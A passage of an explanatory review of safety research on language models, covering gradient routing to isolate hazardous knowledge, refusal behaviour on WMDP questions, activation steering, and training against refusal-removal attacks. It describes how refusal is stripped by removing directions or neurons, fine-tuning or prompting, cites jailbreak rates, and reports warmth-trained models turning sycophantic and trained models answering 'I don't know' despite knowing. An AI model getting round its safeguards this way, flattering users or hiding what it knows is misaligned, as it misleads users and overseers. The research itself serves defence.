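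LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this experiment. With LoRA, the developer trains a filtered model and then adds a small adapter for each sensitive subject, which also keeps the knowledge in a removable place but doesn't require gradient routing. GRAM was as good at virology with all four modules on as with one, while combining the LoRA adapters made the model worse. This could matter in practice, because four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

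Missing labels made a bigger difference. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module active, while the other methods had to treat it as general text. With all modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its general performance was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

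This is the best argument for assigning knowledge a place instead of filtering it out. But the researchers removed the labels at random, and a real classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be random. A classifier would probably miss documents unlike typical virology papers, such as a discussion in slang or a protocol inside a long manual. Those may also be the documents a virology module absorbs least well. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question.

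### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. At every size, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on both general text and the removed subjects. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly general language, which helps with every subject, while larger models learn more subject-specific material.

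There was only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined batches during training. The falling ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, but in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether the remaining knowledge is enough to be dangerous, which a safety test would need to establish.

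Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Nobody knows how GRAM would interact with post-training, which might strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

### Overlap, prompts and rediscovery

Harmful and useful knowledge overlap here, as they do in unlearning. Cloud and colleagues point out that even if a developer removed every document about biological weapons, a model might learn enough from general biology sources to make one. They claim only that gradient routing may offer a better trade-off between safety and usefulness, not that it eliminates the trade-off.

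GRAM handles the overlap between useful and dangerous knowledge partly by changing who has access. Its virology module learns from virology papers in general, so switching it off removes useful knowledge along with the harmful kind, but a vetted laboratory can use a version with the module on. That seems more practical than separating safe virology from dangerous virology inside the network. Ordinary users still get a model that is weaker in medicine and biology, and switching off the module doesn't remove dangerous knowledge that the general weights have picked up from other subjects.

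As with edited models, a user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Filtered models are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM to be too. They see SGTM as one layer of protection among several. A very capable model might also deduce the missing facts. None of these experiments tested that, and a five-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text would be a poor guide to what a frontier model could deduce.

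In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' paper, one commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually and rederive missing knowledge. Another replied that it would, because feeding a model large amounts of virology takes extra computation, which a company running the model on its own servers could notice and stop. This answer is reasonable for closed models but much less reassuring for open ones, since nobody monitors the prompts after a user downloads the weights.

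### Could a disposition have a place too?

SGTM and GRAM sort text by subject. A developer who wanted to store a tendency such as flattery in a chosen part of the model would have to label how the model behaves instead.

Cloud and colleagues tried something like this with a small network trained to move around a five-by-five grid containing two targets, a diamond and a ghost. The network had two modules, one for each target. When the researchers could see which target the network had reached, they trained only the matching module. Otherwise, they trained both. After training, they switched off the ghost module, and the network headed for the diamond. The method gave useful results even when they could identify only 1 percent of the targets. However, the network still moved onto the ghost if the ghost was on the shortest path to the diamond.

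They speculate that dispositions might be easier to assign to a place than capabilities. Defending a computer system and attacking one require many of the same skills, but the inclination to attack might be separate. Deleting a disposition is also risky, because the remaining modules might badly handle the situations that the deleted one used to control. A developer would normally repair such damage with more training, but that could change the model's dispositions again.

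## Can a tendency be changed without changing what the model knows?

Developers can often change whether a model refuses, flatters or sounds warm with little effect on its scores on knowledge tests. But a new tendency can also change how often the model gives an answer it has learned, and users can't easily tell this apart from a loss of knowledge.

### The same questions with and without options

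A model's refusals can change while its knowledge stays the same, even if no one edits the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on the WMDP questions about hazardous subjects in two formats. One kept the four options and asked for a letter. The other removed the options, rewording "Which of the following genes" as "What genes", and let the model answer in its own words. The researchers asked Llama each open question ten times and Qwen eight times, then grouped the questions by how often the model refused.

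When given answer options, the models almost never refused, even on questions whose open version they refused most of the time. Accuracy was also roughly the same in every group. In several subjects, Llama chose the right letter at least as often on questions it usually refused as on questions it never refused. Llama's refusals therefore didn't predict which answers it could pick out. It might still have been unable to answer the open questions in full, because recognising an answer is easier than writing one.

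The tuned lens showed roughly when each response forms. In Llama, the right letter became likely at layers 15 to 18 of 32, and in Qwen at layers 22 to 25 of 36. For open questions, the researchers tracked the first word of a typical refusal, such as "I" in "I can't". This word gradually became more likely over layers 11 to 25 in Llama and 16 to 35 in Qwen. The ranges overlap, so the two processes don't occupy separate sets of layers.

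Llama's vectors also pointed less towards the refusal direction when the question had answer options. On questions it usually refused, the cosine similarity at layer 11 was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format and just under 0.04 with options. For harmless requests it was about 0.03. Removing the refusal direction from the multiple-choice prompts hardly changed the probabilities of the letters, so choosing an answer doesn't seem to depend on that direction. The result for Qwen is much weaker, because the similarities were near zero in both formats and there were only 67 refused questions to compare.

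The researchers tested whether choosing a letter holds refusal back by switching off the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers made little difference. This is some evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but a probability of 0.05 would rarely produce a refusal, and in Qwen the probability of the refusal word stayed close to zero.

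The instruction to reply with only a letter reduced refusal more than the options themselves did. When Llama was told that it faced a multiple-choice question, the probability of the refusal word was still 0.34 to 0.52. Adding the instruction cut it to about 0.05. Because the instruction rules out "I can't" as a reply, part of the effect may be the model following a format.

A high score on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, is evidence that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not that it would share it. A low score after unlearning is unlikely to be due to refusal, since models hardly ever refuse multiple-choice questions, but the knowledge may be hidden in some other way. Measuring both knowledge and refusal requires testing with both multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests.

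### Why a small change reaches every topic

An edit to a tendency can push every input the same way, so it doesn't need to work through one subject's key as a ROME edit does.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's vector scores above 3 along the refusal direction. Requests about poison, malware and fraud score 5, 6 and 4, and a request for a cake recipe scores 0. Subtracting 4 from every score stops all three refusals, without touching anything the model knows about poison, malware or fraud. Adding 4 instead makes the model refuse to discuss cake. (The numbers are invented, and real refusals depend on more than one direction.)

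A developer could make such a shift permanent by adding one fixed vector to the output of one layer. In Llama 3 8B, that vector would have 4,096 numbers, while the model has eight billion parameters. Changing what the model knows about the same three topics would take a separate edit for each fact.

Steering one behaviour usually has side effects on others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as giving brief answers, taking the initiative and admitting uncertainty, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered one behaviour at a time and had another language model score the answers for all 67. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, while steering in random directions changed almost nothing. A single pattern, from terse to elaborate answers, explained about 64 percent of the variation.

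The side effects of steering are not always symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing directions in advance also did little to predict side effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of their variation, and a vector with low similarity to the refusal direction could still affect refusal. Ong and colleagues measured behaviour rather than factual accuracy, so their results don't show whether steering changes what the model knows.

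### How little refusal depends on

If a small change can give a model a tendency, another can remove it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data is harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains few requests that a model should refuse, so probably little in it corrects a gradual drift towards compliance.

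Refusal also seems to depend on a small share of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) reviews several studies in which removing 1 to 5 percent of a model's neurons badly weakened its refusals but had little effect on its general abilities. If those neurons had also held much of the model's knowledge, its general abilities should have declined too.

The separation isn't perfect. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko point out that some of these neurons have other functions, and that removing all of them together also makes a model worse at unrelated tasks. The result also doesn't show that the tendency to refuse is stored in those neurons. They could be a bottleneck that a signal computed elsewhere has to pass through.

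### Teaching a model more than one way to refuse

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that can control refusal, but removing just one is often enough to stop a model refusing. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call this "fail-open", like an electric lock that opens in a power cut. They tried to build models that keep refusing when one mechanism fails, using ten rounds of training:

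1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and all those found in earlier rounds, from every layer while the model reads harmful requests, and train it to refuse anyway.
3. In the same round, train the model on harmless requests with nothing removed, so that its answers stay close to the original ones.

They then attacked five models with six kinds of jailbreak. They also checked for needless refusals, using 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and measured general ability with six tests of reading, reasoning and common sense:

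| Model | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 58.5% → 57.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 61.2% → 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 61.2% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 67.5% → 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 68.4% → 68.0% |

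General ability barely changed, but four of the five models refused more harmless requests. Coalson and Hong report that the models answered an average of 88.5 percent of harmless requests, but that figure is high partly because it includes ordinary requests that models seldom refuse.

The training seems to have given the model separate ways to refuse. When the researchers removed all ten directions from the retrained Llama 3 8B, harmful requests succeeded only 1 percent of the time. In a comparison model, each training round had removed only the newest direction, and removing all ten from that model raised the success rate to 97 percent. But the last five directions in the main version were hardly active on any prompt, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had begun to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture.

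Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did something similar with neurons. They trained the model to prefer safe answers while switching off the neurons most closely linked to refusal. They did this in stages, starting with the most important neurons, and switched them all back on at the end. They tested four models of two to eight billion parameters with an attack that removes neurons. They scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing harmful help. The original models scored 0.71 to 0.81, and the retrained ones scored 0.11 to 0.33. Gemma 2 2B scored 0.23 with the full method but 0.50 when they switched off random neurons during training instead, so the choice of neurons mattered.

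After retraining with this method, the models refused 1 to 4 percent of a set of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 to 5 percent before. Their MMLU scores changed little, with results ranging from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.7. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14 points. Given the small changes on MMLU, the models probably became more careful about repeating falsehoods rather than learning many new facts.

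*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of protection while a developer fine-tunes a model for another task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The method updates the list of refusal neurons every 200 training steps, because refusal moves to new neurons during training. In three models of seven or eight billion parameters, an attack that removes neurons succeeded 81 to 89 percent of the time without the protection and 2 to 4 percent with it. Without the updates to the list, the attack on Llama succeeded 29 percent of the time.

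With Gao and colleagues' protection, accuracy on the four tasks they tried was 1 to 7 percentage points lower than without it. The largest loss was on school mathematics in Qwen2.5 7B. They also didn't measure needless refusals in their main experiments, which is a serious gap because the training rewards a model for refusing even with part of its network switched off.

In all three studies, refusal changed much more than general ability did. When Coalson and Hong's method clearly made a model worse, it was mostly by increasing needless refusals, which are also a tendency. Their training used only about 10,000 examples per round, so the few directions or neurons that refusal normally depends on may just be where ordinary training happened to put it.

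Fine-tuning can still remove refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can do that. Unlearned facts are vulnerable to relearning for much the same reason, except that an attacker who trains away a refusal doesn't need to supply any of the dangerous knowledge.

### Does steering a trait lower accuracy?

Moderately steering a trait usually doesn't make a model forget much, which suggests that traits and facts aren't thoroughly mixed together. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which steering lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points, although strong steering made the model's writing worse. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports changes typically under 5 percent on both MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

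The cost also depends on how researchers steer. Herbster and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Adding the same vector to every token largely restored the trait, but it lowered Llama's scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers. They got better results by changing only tokens on the wrong side of a boundary:

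h′ = h + 2α(m − h · u)u, if h · u is below m

Here u is the trait's direction, rescaled to length one, m is the boundary between honest and dishonest text, and α is the strength. Setting α = 1 reflects the vector across the boundary. If u is (1, 0) and m is 2, the vector (−1, 4) becomes (5, 4), while (3, 4) stays the same.

This version preserved the models' abilities best. A similar method, which moves every token below the boundary to a fixed target, lowered Llama's scores when the trait was honesty. Tokens from ordinary test questions were often near or below the honesty boundary, so the method also steered text that had nothing to do with lying. At least some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from steering too broadly, and isn't evidence that honesty and factual knowledge are stored in the same place.

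Adding knowledge by steering is also hard. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits and misaligned behaviour, but was much worse at making a model play particular public figures. Playing a real person takes facts about that person, which a general push in one direction can't easily supply. However, the steered replies scored 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, so some of the steering may have been too strong.

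### Warmth and wrong answers

Training a tendency into the weights can also make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. On four tests covering trivia, medicine, common falsehoods and disinformation, the models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

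Scores on MMLU and school mathematics stayed about the same, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to have caused the problem, because when the researchers trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

The warm models' mistakes also depended on what the user said. The error gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. A user's sadness doesn't change which facts a model has stored, so much of the increase probably reflects a change in what the model tends to say. That explanation works less well for plain trivia questions, where errors still rose by 4.9 points. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only the models' answers, so they can't rule out that the warm models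 lost some knowledge or access to it. The journal version of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, reports the same trade-off.

Warmth training didn't change how often models refused harmful requests in Ibrahim and colleagues' test, but Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that it makes models easier to jailbreak. They ask whether warmth itself causes this or the way developers build the training data does, and they propose training on examples in which disagreeable users get warm, calming replies.

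### From reactions to beliefs

A model that acquires a tendency can also acquire a belief, at least about itself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) borrowed from cognitive behavioural therapy Beck's cognitive model, in which a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts to events, what they remember and how they explain what happened. They use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses that works this way, and do not claim that a model experiences anything.

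In one study, researchers trained ten open models, from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions written from one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The researchers then gave it new situations and six possible replies, one for each belief, and asked about things the training hadn't covered, such as how to cope with a setback or why it had happened. The models picked the reply that matched their training 31 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent before training. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect.

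The belief also changed how the models answered factual questions. Wu and colleagues compared "incapable" and "capable" versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. The incapable versions chose "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often. When the researchers removed that option, the two versions' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points. On questions that both could answer, the incapable version chose "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often.

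The training data contained no factual questions, so nobody reading it would have expected this. A developer could easily mistake the result for successful unlearning. A test of hazardous knowledge that lets a model say "I don't know" should therefore include a version without that option.

Wu and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention weights and left the MLP layers unchanged. This may be one reason the knowledge survived, if MLP layers supply most facts. However, Peng and colleagues showed that changes to attention can also cut off access to memories. Adding a single direction to an untrained model reproduced at most 30 to 60 percent of the shift towards a belief, depending on the model, so one direction probably doesn't account for the whole belief.

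Tendency and knowledge were less cleanly separated in Qwen3-8B, where versions with negative beliefs were 1.5 to 5.5 points less accurate on factual questions than versions with positive ones. It is also unclear how much the trained pattern resembles a belief. In Llama, much of the shift came from a preference for certain replies regardless of the situation. Subtracting that preference reduced the shift from about 22 points to 6, and what remained was no longer specific to the trained belief.
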